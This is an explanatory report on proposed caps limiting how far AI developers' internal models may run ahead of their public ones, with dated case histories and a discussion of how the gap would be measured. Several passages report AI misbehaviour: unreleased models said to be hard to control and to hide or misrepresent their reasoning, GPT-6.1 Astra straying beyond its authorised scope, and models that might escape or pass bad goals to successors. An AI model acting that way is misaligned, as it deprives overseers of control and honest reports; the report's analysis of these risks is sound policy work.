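# Caps on the gap between a developer's internal and public AI models

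## What would a cap require, and who has proposed one?

A cap on the internal-public gap is a proposed rule that would limit how much more advanced an AI developer's internal models can be than the models available to the public. This gap arises in the ordinary course of business, as a developer's staff use a new model to write code and run experiments for weeks or months before customers get access. Some models are never released to customers.

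Writers on AI policy proposed several versions of the cap in 2026, in a long scenario, blog posts and interviews. Nobody appears to have enacted one. The versions differ in how they measure the gap (in days, test scores or computing power) and in who gets access. Some are no longer than a sentence, so most of their details still need to be drafted.

### From training to public deployment

Take a developer whose best public model is A, and follow its next model, B.

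The developer first trains the model by running text, code and practice tasks through a large neural network. The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. Engineers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and a late checkpoint may be a usable model some time before training ends.

In testing, staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure how well a checkpoint programs or reasons, whether it would help someone make a weapon, and whether it follows its instructions. A model that is only being tested does no work for the company. In practice, testing overlaps with all the later stages, since a developer can keep testing a model long after its staff have started to rely on it.

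Internal deployment begins when the developer makes B available for the company's own work. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, describes this as the stage when employees can use the model and the model can do AI research and development on its own, but the general public has no access. A footnote adds that access may be limited to a silo within the company. A rule that takes effect at internal deployment would therefore have to cover both models available to the whole staff and models available only to a small group.

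Limited release gives B to selected outside organisations. The same post gives Project Glasswing, with its limited number of outside partners, as an example. It does not count this as public deployment, on the grounds that a limited release probably misses most of the benefit of wide use, which shows what a model can really do and lets society at large notice. A developer therefore could not satisfy a cap of this kind by giving B to fifty banks and software firms.

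In the last stage, public deployment, anyone who signs up or pays can use B through an app or through a programming interface that lets outside software call the model.

The middle stages can last for months. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on February 24, 2026, and the public still could not use it when the post appeared about four months later.

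The internal-public gap is the distance between a developer's best internally deployed model and its best publicly deployed one. Suppose the best public model is A, staff start working with a better model, B, on March 1, and the developer releases B on July 1. For those four months, the gap is the distance from A to B. If staff have moved on to a still better model, C, in June, the gap on July 1 becomes the distance from B to C. If this pattern continues, the public never catches up, even though every model is released after a few months. Under this definition, a model still in training or testing adds nothing to the gap, however good it is, because staff are not working with it yet.

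AI research automation, the use of AI systems to design, train and test better ones, makes the gap between internal and public models a policy question rather than a commercial detail. If a model helps build its successor, each month of exclusive use increases its owner's lead, and supporters of a cap hope it would keep this from ending in a concentration of power. *Beware delaying public deployment* also raises the concern that an internal model with bad goals may pass them on to the next model it builds before anyone outside has seen either one.

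### What *AI 2040* asks for

The broadest version of the idea appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, an imagined future in which governments follow the group's advice, and the group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, defined here as AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper, until 2040. Racing would have produced it in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project as a nonprofit research foundation and says the scenario has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen.

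For 2027, the scenario includes an "incremental AI policy wishlist" of steps the US government could take without a treaty. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay mostly hostile to the plan, names the item on the gap between internal and public models as one of two elements its author likes. In the essay's words, the scenario recommends trying to "limit the gap between the intelligence of internal and external model deployments", which the essay explains as the difference between what employees of Anthropic or OpenAI can use and what everyone else can use. As the essay reports it, the recommendation includes no number and no way to measure "intelligence", and "trying to limit" could mean anything from a statute with penalties to a stated policy aim.

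In the scenario, Congress also passes a fictional AI Transparency Act of 2027. According to an unsigned summary of *AI 2040* on a link-collecting site, the Act requires companies to report their model specifications (the documents that set out how a model should behave) and to limit the gap between internal and external deployment. The summary is weak evidence that the Act includes such a limit, and again there is no figure for it.

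On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo grouped the Act with "incrementalist reforms" that are good but do not seriously change the picture, because the companies in the scenario are still racing after it passes. The measures that do change the picture come later, in the deal with China. Developers then publish practically everything about how they train models except the weights, and the deal forbids the fast loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. In another podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo said it is bad to have a huge gap between what the public understands and can use and what some company or government project has. But he expects the transparency and the slower pace to let other companies and countries catch up without a separate rule to close the gap.

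In Plan A, then, a limit on the gap is a temporary measure for the years before a treaty. It may deserve more weight than the scenario gives it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that one possible regret about *AI 2040* was that almost nothing important happens until the two governments strike their deal. He now thinks serious domestic regulation could and probably should come first. If he is right, the items on the wishlist would have to be effective without a treaty for a time.

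In the later years of the scenario, an international body called the Consortium steers AI development, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the line that "AIs that are released publicly by the Consortium should be bad at AI research." The authors evidently worry about a gap in general usefulness but would deliberately restrict public models in the one skill that drives the research loop. A drafter who took "limit the gap" from the wishlist would have to decide whether research skill counts towards the gap.

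### A limit in days or in points

A developer can't follow a rule to "limit the gap" until someone chooses a unit for measuring it. There are two obvious units, and the descriptions of the wishlist would fit either, though the word "intelligence" fits the second better.

A time-lag cap would let a developer use a model internally for only a set number of days, unless by then it had released that model, or one equally capable, to the public. If the limit were 90 days, for example, a developer whose staff began using B on March 1 would have until May 30 to release B, release something as good, or take B away from its staff. By the dates that *Beware delaying public deployment* gives for Mythos, Anthropic's 90 days would have run out on May 25, about a month before the post appeared.

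This rule relies mostly on a deadline, but the words "equally capable" still require some measurement of capability, because someone has to judge whether two models are equal. Without those words, a developer that had abandoned B for good commercial reasons, in favour of a better and cheaper model already on sale, would still have to publish B. The rule also has to specify how updates are treated. If every new checkpoint counts as a new model with a fresh 90 days, a developer could swap in a slightly different version on day 89 and keep doing so indefinitely.

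A capability-margin cap ignores the calendar and compares scores. On whatever measure the rule adopts, at any moment:

*score of the best internal model − score of the best public model ≤ the permitted margin.*

Suppose the public model, A, scores 100 on an index of many tests, the internal model, B, scores 110, and the margin is 6. The developer would break the rule as soon as its staff used B. It could keep B out of internal use until the public had a model scoring at least 104. That model could be an earlier checkpoint of B or a smaller model trained in a similar way, so a margin cap never requires the developer to release its best model, only one within the margin.

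This kind of cap also makes the developer decide about release earlier. Under a time limit, the developer can deploy B internally and decide weeks later whether to release it. A margin requires it to know B's score before anyone at the company starts work with B, which gives testing a legal weight it would not otherwise have. If progress stalled with B only 5 points above A, the developer could keep B to itself for years without breaching the cap.

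### Public release before research use

*Beware delaying public deployment* gives the strictest version in a footnote. It says the best policy for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research and development would be for companies to release them publicly before using them for their own AI research.

This is equivalent to a time-lag cap of zero days that applies to only one kind of use. The developer could still test B, or let its lawyers and accountants work with it, but could not use B to design C until B was on sale. The rule might also exempt a model that is a good coding assistant but far from able to take over research. Whoever writes the rule would have to define both "nearly capable" and "research". The line around research is hard to draw because an engineer who asks B to repair a data pipeline may be using the same code for product work and for preparing a training run.

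One of the two objections the footnote addresses is that some models would be too dangerous to release. The reply is that a model that would pose an unacceptable risk if deployed, inside or outside the company, may be too dangerous even to train, since someone might steal it, it might escape on its own, or it might persuade people to deploy it. This reply is stronger for a model that could act on its own than for one whose main danger is a malicious customer, because a company has a better chance of guarding one file than of policing millions of users.

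The other objection is that internal use helps a developer find out whether a model has the intended goals. According to the footnote, this objection has some force, but it would still be better for a new model to start in settings where less is at stake than in AI research. That seems a reasonable argument against making research the first use, but it does not show that the public should get the model before, say, the company's own customer-support desk.

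The post mainly recommends against delaying public deployment unless development and internal deployment are delayed too. This is milder than the proposal in its footnote and is not quite a cap. The recommendation is aimed at safety measures that apply only to public release. California's SB 53, according to the post, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model publicly. Such a requirement can delay public release while work inside the company continues. Under the post's recommendation, a government that wanted three more months of testing before B went on sale would also have to keep B from the developer's research teams for those three months.

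The author warns at the start that the post is less polished than usual and that they could easily change their mind, and calls the recommendation tentative. They spend several pages on their concern about policies that widen the gap, but only a few lines on the release-before-use rule, without saying who would enforce it.

### Access for rivals instead of the public

A different approach, "internal model transparency", does not require public release. A developer that deploys a model internally must immediately give researchers at competing developers access to the same model. If the company's own staff get B on March 1, researchers at its rivals get it that day too. The company may release B to customers in July or not at all.

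Strictly speaking, this rule limits the gap between developers, not the gap between a developer's internal and public models. It belongs with the other proposals because it targets the same advantage, the exclusive use of a better research tool.

The cap is meant to change developers' incentives. Suppose one developer has strong coding models and another has better data for scientific work. Today the first can use its private coding model to speed up its research and overtake the second in science. If it had to share that model, the second could combine it with its own data and stay ahead. An outstanding research tool would no longer put its owner ahead, so each developer would have less reason to rush to build one and more reason to spend its money elsewhere. The regulator would not need to decide whether any given model is safe.

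Developers care about access to each other's tools. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models after OpenAI staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in the weeks before GPT-5 launched. Under internal model transparency, Anthropic would have had to give OpenAI access to its models, including unreleased ones.

The incentive would weaken but not disappear, because coding models earn a great deal from ordinary customers and developers would keep building them for that revenue alone. A company could also evade the rule by serving its rivals a weakened version of B or by charging a price nobody would pay, so the rule would have to address both. It would also need a list of the firms that count as rivals, and someone to update it as new developers appear. A place on the list would be valuable, because it would give a firm access to every leading company's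 newest models on the same day as that company's own researchers. Extending access to trusted outside evaluators would be a modest addition, and would let people with no stake in the race examine models that only their developers see now.

### A split of computing power

Developers split their computing power between serving customers and research, which includes training new models. A rule could fix the proportions. In its summary of the Kokotajlo interview, 80,000 Hours lists "compute budget limits" in the incremental wishlist, and gives the example of requiring that 80% of computing power serve customers and 20% go to research and development. This is the only form of the idea that comes with a number.

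The split would affect the gap indirectly. The developer could still keep B in-house for as long as it liked, but it would build C more slowly. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo roughly guessed that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast, and a tenth as much makes it about three times as slow. Suppose a developer now spends 60% of its computing power on research and the rule brings this down to 20%. By the same estimate, this threefold cut would slow research by a factor of about 1.7. If the developer still released each model four months after its staff first used it, the gap would be unchanged in months but only about 60% as large in capability, because the in-house models would have improved less in that time.

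The effect would also wear off as a company's total computing power grew. If the total tripled, 20% of it would provide as much computing for research as 60% did before. If the total doubled every year, that would take about 19 months. Keeping research slow for longer would require lowering the percentage as the data centres grew, or capping research computing in absolute terms.

The split has an advantage over the other rules because it would give a developer a commercial reason to release B early, without a legal deadline. A developer that reserves four fifths of its machines for customers needs customers to use them, and a good model attracts more of them than a mediocre one. This fits what Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, that he would much prefer AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last, and thinks they are doing the opposite.

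A working rule would have to specify how to count the company's own agents, the copies of B that write code and run experiments for its researchers. Answering a researcher's question uses the hardware in much the same way as answering a customer's. If the rule counted the agents as research, they would compete with training runs for the same 20%, and the company would have much less compute left for training if it automated its research. If they counted as customer use, a developer could automate research on a vast scale and report it as serving customers.

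Kokotajlo called the limit on research budgets "somewhat ambitious". He also thought it was more feasible than people in Washington would expect, and said that some researchers at the AI companies were interested in doing something like it.

### What a cap leaves alone

None of these rules limits how capable a model may be. Plan A adds a separate ceiling on capability. In the mid-2030s of its scenario, governments halt progress at AI that outperforms top human experts until researchers have worked out how to control anything stronger. With only a gap cap, a company could go straight on to superintelligence, as long as the public got each step within the permitted days or points. A ceiling alone would not stop a company that had reached it from keeping its model to itself for a decade.

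That second possibility matters for anyone drawn to the idea by fear of losing control of AI. A gap cap would give outsiders an earlier look at more capable models, but it would not stop developers from building them. For that, *AI 2040* relies on its other measures, above all the ban on letting AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

Other proposals call for disclosure rather than a cap. The Institute for Progress recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development* proposes telling the public when a developer first observes a major new capability. A company could comply with both and still keep the model in-house indefinitely.

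## How far ahead of public models are internal ones now?

The best-documented gap lasted 105 days, from the start of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 to the public release of a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. Other gaps are harder to measure, usually because the company doesn't say when its staff started using the model or has no plan to release it.

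### GPT-4, seven months from training to release

Long waits between training and release predate the debate about them. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model). OpenAI released the model on March 14, 2023, first to paying ChatGPT users. The wait was 195 to 225 days, depending on which day in August training ended. During that time, OpenAI tested the model and trained it further to refuse harmful requests.

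This interval overstates the internal-public gap because it starts when training ended, not when staff began to rely on the model. OpenAI said at launch that employees were already using GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, but didn't say since when. The head start also mattered less than it would now, because GPT-4 could help a programmer but do very little AI research on its own. Months of exclusive use therefore did little to speed up work on its successor.

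### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The model had first passed a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic held this review, its first of this kind, because early results in training had pointed to very strong capabilities.

The public learned of the model on March 26, day 30, through a data leak. Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post in which Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and said it planned to give access first to people who defend software.

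The limited release came on April 7, day 42. It went to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). These organisations could use the model only for cybersecurity work, while Anthropic's own staff could use it for research. The 42 days therefore measure how long a few dozen organisations waited for one kind of use. Anthropic decided against a general release mainly because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. According to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its in-house safety rules, did not require this decision.

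On May 28 Anthropic released a better public model, Opus 4.8. It announced the same day that "swift progress" on safeguards would soon let it offer Mythos-level models to all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Fable 5 followed on June 9, day 105.

The 105 days run from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the public release of Fable 5, a later model in the same class. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a new model with two configurations that share the same weights. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 goes to everyone with extra safeguards added.

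A rule that required the developer to release the same model would give a very different figure. Mythos Preview's interval would still be open, and would have reached 273 days by November 24. For Mythos 5, whose weights the public got in the form of Fable 5, the interval was probably 63 days or less, because Anthropic still called Mythos Preview its most capable model on April 7 and its staff had presumably not started using the successor by then. A time-lag cap that lets a developer release an equally capable model instead would use the 105 days, provided Fable 5 is as capable as Mythos Preview.

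In most areas, Anthropic's public model Fable 5 seems to be about as capable as the company's best model. In June Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained, and Fable 5 scores about the same when its safeguards aren't triggered. Those safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen what passes through the model for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on frontier AI development. When the cybersecurity classifier flags something, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and on cyber tests Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. An Opus model also takes over when the AI development classifier flags tasks such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips.

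The June 9 release closed less of the gap than the 105 days suggest in AI development, the skill that makes the gap a policy question. Anthropic's engineers can use Mythos 5 for their own coding, but an outside engineer who asks Fable 5 for help with a frontier pretraining pipeline gets a response from an Opus model. Anthropic intends this difference and has set no date for ending it.

Some of the public may also have waited longer than 105 days. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which appeared later in June, lists US export controls on Fable among the measures that delayed public deployment.

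### Model 2

Anthropic's staff soon had a stronger model than the public again. In a risk report published on August 14, the company disclosed "Model 2", an internal model it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff were using Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work (longer tasks that a model does by itself) and generating data. Anthropic trains its models partly on data from other models, so Model 2 may already be influencing models that customers will use.

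Anthropic's statements narrow down when its staff began using Model 2. On June 9 it called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, so Model 2 could not have been finished by then. By August 14 staff were using Model 2 heavily. The risk report covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so staff had probably started using Model 2 by that date. Even if Fable 5 is counted as fully equal to Mythos 5, the public was level with Anthropic's staff for at most 66 days, and probably no more than 36.

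Anthropic describes Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz thinks the earlier jump was worth several ordinary release cycles, so the step to Model 2 could be much smaller and still match the improvement from a normal new model. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

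Anthropic told Axios that it kept Model 2 in-house because the model was one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates but never intends to release. That may well be true, but a model that staff rely on heavily for coding is internally deployed, whatever its original purpose. The same report mentions a Model 1, which Mowshowitz describes as broadly similar to the two Mythos models and unlikely to see wide use even inside Anthropic, so it adds little or nothing to the gap.

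It is unclear whether the gap that Model 2 opened has since closed. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and wrote in their system card that the models had the strongest cyber capabilities "of any model we have released". That comparison leaves out Model 2, whereas in June the company had compared Mythos 5 with every model it had trained. The narrower wording may be an accident, but outsiders have no score for Model 2 to compare with one for Fable 5.1.

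### OpenAI's unreleased models

Public information shows only that the gap for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at least 27 days. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release for that reason. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI had also paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls, so staff were already using the model. OpenAI then concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. It planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that the release began on September 3. As with Fable 5, the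 public version is deliberately weaker at cybersecurity than the internal one.

Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its testers had authorised.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra created a gap with no end date if its researchers kept using the model for their work. If OpenAI withheld the model from them as well as from customers, the decision held back internal and public use equally, which is what *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends. The report of the shelving covered tests and the release, but not whether researchers kept using the model.

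On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased mathematics model had produced, and warned that the results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. OpenAI had used the same model for a result it announced in September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes that result as a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

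A model that produces hundreds of papers is past the stage of testing. Its internal use had begun by the end of September, at least 55 days before November 24, when Axios still described it as unreleased. OpenAI's publication is good evidence of a gap between internal and public models in mathematics, but weaker evidence of a gap in AI research. In AI research, a model has to choose experiments, run them on real machines and notice when a result is wrong, and no proof checker can confirm the answer.

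### The Axios report of November 2026

The most sweeping claim about the current gap comes from the Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on November 24. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to her. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. The sources also said that the strongest models are hard or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some of them hide or misrepresent their reasoning.

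Mills reports that some people at the companies now ask whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Customers might then get products for business, science or mathematics built on a model they could not use directly. Others want to stop training new models. Keeping future models internal would make the gap between internal and public models permanent, while stopping training would freeze it at its present size.

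In the statements Mills quotes, OpenAI and Anthropic neither confirm nor deny that their unreleased models are far ahead. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

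With two dozen sources, the debate is probably real. The word "far" is harder to assess because it comes without a model name, a test score or a date. Anthropic's last on-record description, in August, was "somewhat more capable". Both descriptions could be accurate if a much better model arrived during the autumn, but the sources may also have been describing the same kind of step in stronger words. Employees who fear a technology have reason to stress its power, as does a company selling shares, and Anthropic's shares had started trading days before the article appeared.

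The article's most concrete example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20. He said he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He published no conventional paper because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Instead, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

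The proof has held up. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it a day later, after running several independent checking programs. Such programs can confirm that a proof follows from its premises, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the reviewers found that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately checked all 175,187 files and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two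 years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

None of this checking shows which version of Claude did the work. Alpöge's announcement did not name one, and Anthropic had made no public statement when IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* covered it. Mills writes that Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version, but gives no source. This is plausible, because *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), an article on the minor news site Freedom Bunker, reports that in August Anthropic had credited an unreleased Claude with an earlier advance on the same hypothesis.

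Even if an unreleased model found the proof, that would not show how far ahead of public models it is. Measuring the gap would require a public Claude to attempt the same problem with the same mathematician and as much computing time, and no such attempt appears in the coverage. Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from October 6 to November 16, and those six weeks of a specialist's guidance may account for part of the result. A large computing budget that few customers would pay for may also have contributed.

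### The intervals compared

The table gives the intervals in days, with "at least" marking those that lack a start or end date. If the start date is missing, the count begins on the latest date by which internal use must have begun. If the interval is still open, the count ends on November 24, 2026.

| Model | First internal deployment | Limited release | Public release | Interval in days | Source |
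|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not established; training ended August 2022 | Not established | March 14, 2023 | 195–225 from end of training | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None | 42 to limited release; 273 and still open | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, as the equal of Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 (Mythos Preview) | April 7, 2026 (Mythos Preview) | June 9, 2026 | 105 | Anthropic, Anthropic |
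| Claude Fable 5, same weights as Mythos 5 | Not established; probably after April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (Mythos 5) | June 9, 2026 | Probably 63 or less | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 7, 2026 | Trusted testers, for the strongest cyber capabilities | From September 3, 2026 | At least 27 | Reuters, Axios |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Between June 9 and August 14, 2026 | None reported | None planned | At least 102 | Axios |
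| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | None reported | None reported | At least 55 | OpenAI, Mills |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not established | None reported | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Not known | Reuters |
| Claude "research" version | By October 6, 2026, if it produced the whole proof | None reported | None reported | At least 49 | Freedom Bunker, Mills |

GPT-4 was released about seven months after its training ended. Mythos Preview had been in internal use for three and a half months when a roughly comparable model became public. These completed intervals start at different stages, so they do not show whether waits are getting longer or shorter.

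The wait for a public release no longer always ends in one. GPT-4 eventually went on sale, but in 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public and announced that Model 2 would stay in-house, and OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. When Anthropic and OpenAI released a frontier model, they held back its strongest abilities in certain fields. These cases suggest that the gaps are becoming more open-ended and more dependent on the kind of work, which fits the debate that Mills describes.

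However, counting such cases is a poor way to measure the trend, because disclosure has changed too. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release. If the company has long trained exploratory models that it never meant to sell, earlier versions of Model 2 may have existed without outsiders knowing. The table lists only cases from OpenAI and Anthropic, and other developers may have equally large gaps that they have not disclosed. Even Mythos Preview became public through a leak, after staff had already used it for a month.

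The number of days is also a poor guide to how far ahead a model is. On April 7 Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only 42 days, but it was several release cycles ahead of Opus 4.6, if Mowshowitz is right. Model 2 has been in use for at least 102 days and has no release date. Yet by Anthropic's account it was only somewhat better than Mythos 5, whose weights the public could already use in Fable 5.

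## How would the gap be defined and measured?

Measuring the internal-public gap requires deciding which internal models count, which public model to compare them with, what "public" means and what to measure. A bad choice on any of these can make a cap forbid nothing, or forbid things its supporters never intended. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, for instance, closed the company's gap completely under one reasonable definition but left its cybersecurity gap unchanged under another.

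### Which internal models count?

The broadest rule would cover every checkpoint that any employee works with. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal systems have no customers who need a stable version. Staff can keep training them on company data, connect them to other systems and split off variants, so there is no natural point at which to test them. If every checkpoint had to be scored before use and scoring took a week, each one would probably be out of date by the time staff could use it.

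A rule that covered only named models would be too narrow, because the developer chooses the names. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks until late October 2026. Its report refers to unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October, as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR understood that Anthropic uses different names for them internally.

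A family of models may be a better unit. It would include every model descended from one pretraining run, the early stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. The rule would be based on the strongest member in use, so a developer would gain nothing by relabelling a model. But later training can greatly improve a model, so the rule would need a threshold for how much further training requires a new test.

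It is harder to decide whether versions without safeguards should count. Kwon and Casper write that developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research. Developers may also let internal models read private code or start training runs. On a test of hacking skill, a helpful-only model will beat a public model with the same weights because it doesn't refuse. If helpful-only versions count, the developer can close the gap only by selling a model without safeguards. If they don't count, a developer could do all its research with a helpful-only version of a model far ahead of anything on sale. One option is to compare both models with their safeguards off, and to use the definition of "public" to address what the safeguards withhold.

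The cap would not work if it exempted exploratory versions that a developer never meant to release. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of these, yet Axios reported that Model 2 brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks.

The remaining option is a threshold based on internal use. New York and California already have laws triggered by extensive internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively". The simplest definition is the number of employees who use the model, but it is probably a poor one. If the threshold were 100 employees, a team of 20 could run thousands of copies of a model day and night and stay below it.

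Computing power is a closer measure of how much work a model does. A rule could count a model once it uses 1% of the computing power that a company devotes to running models. A developer could split the work between eight variants at 0.9% each, so the rule would have to add up the computing power used by all the variants in a family. At least Anthropic has relevant records. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI) says that the data METR saw included Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that companies share information about usage, along with capabilities, safety mitigations and governance. A computing threshold would miss a model that staff consulted only a few times, even if it gave them the key idea for their next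 system, but that seems tolerable.

### The developer's own public model, or anyone's?

Whether a developer complies with a cap can depend on which public model its internal model is compared with. For example, a cap might allow a gap of 6 points. A developer's staff use a model that scores 110, its best public model scores 100, and a rival sells the best model on the market, which scores 108. The developer breaches the cap if the baseline is its own public model, since the gap is 10 points, but complies if the baseline is the rival's model, since the gap is only 2.

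The market-wide gap is never larger than the own-model gap, because the best public model from anyone is at least as good as the developer's own. The own-model comparison is therefore stricter, sometimes absurdly so. A struggling company with an internal model at 95 and a public one at 80 would exceed the cap by 9 points, even though anyone could buy a better model than its internal one.

If the aim is to prevent a concentration of power, it makes more sense to compare a developer's internal model with the best public model from any company, since the risk depends on whether the rest of the world has something as good. That comparison doesn't help outsiders find a model's flaws before the model is used to build a successor, because a rival's model may have quite different flaws.

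The market-wide comparison also makes a company's compliance depend on its competitors. If the rival in the example withdrew its model, the developer's gap would grow from 2 points to 10, even though the developer had done nothing.

Scores from different companies are less comparable too. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's two possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second is right, a market-wide cap would compare Anthropic's internal models with rivals' products whose benchmark scores overstate their abilities.

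### What counts as public?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so there was no gap between them on June 9 if measured by weights. If measured by what users can get done, there was also no gap for most work, but there was one in cybersecurity and frontier AI development, where an Opus model answers the requests that Fable 5's safeguards flag. The gap in those fields was still the difference between Mythos 5 and an Opus model, as it had been the day before.

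A company could easily exploit a rule that compared only the weights of its internal and public models. It could sell access to its best model behind a filter that sent nine in ten requests to last year's model, and still report a gap of zero. A rule that compared usable capability in every field would be too strict, because it would require a developer such as Anthropic to sell hacking capabilities to the public. A compromise would list the fields in which a developer may hold capability back. Cybersecurity and biology would surely be on that list. AI development is a harder case, because exempting it would remove most of the reason for having a cap.

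GPT-6 Astra raises the same problem because OpenAI reserved the model's strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers. The public and restricted versions might score almost the same on a broad index, but a cybersecurity test would show a gap for as long as the restriction lasted.

The size of that gap would also depend on how the safeguard works. In a test of 100 hacking tasks, the full model might solve 80 and its predecessor 50. If the safeguard flags all 100, a developer that passes them to the predecessor would have a public score of 50 and a gap of 30, while one that refuses them would have a score of 0 and a gap of 80. A cap would therefore push developers towards handing requests to a weaker model, even where refusing is safer.

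A shared name is weak evidence that a public model is as capable as the internal one. In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3-preview, which scored nearly 80% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles. The o3 that it released the following spring scored lower, as ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, confirmed. In August 2025, eight months after the presentation, The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported that o3-preview was still well ahead of every other model on the test, with Grok 4 next at about 68%.

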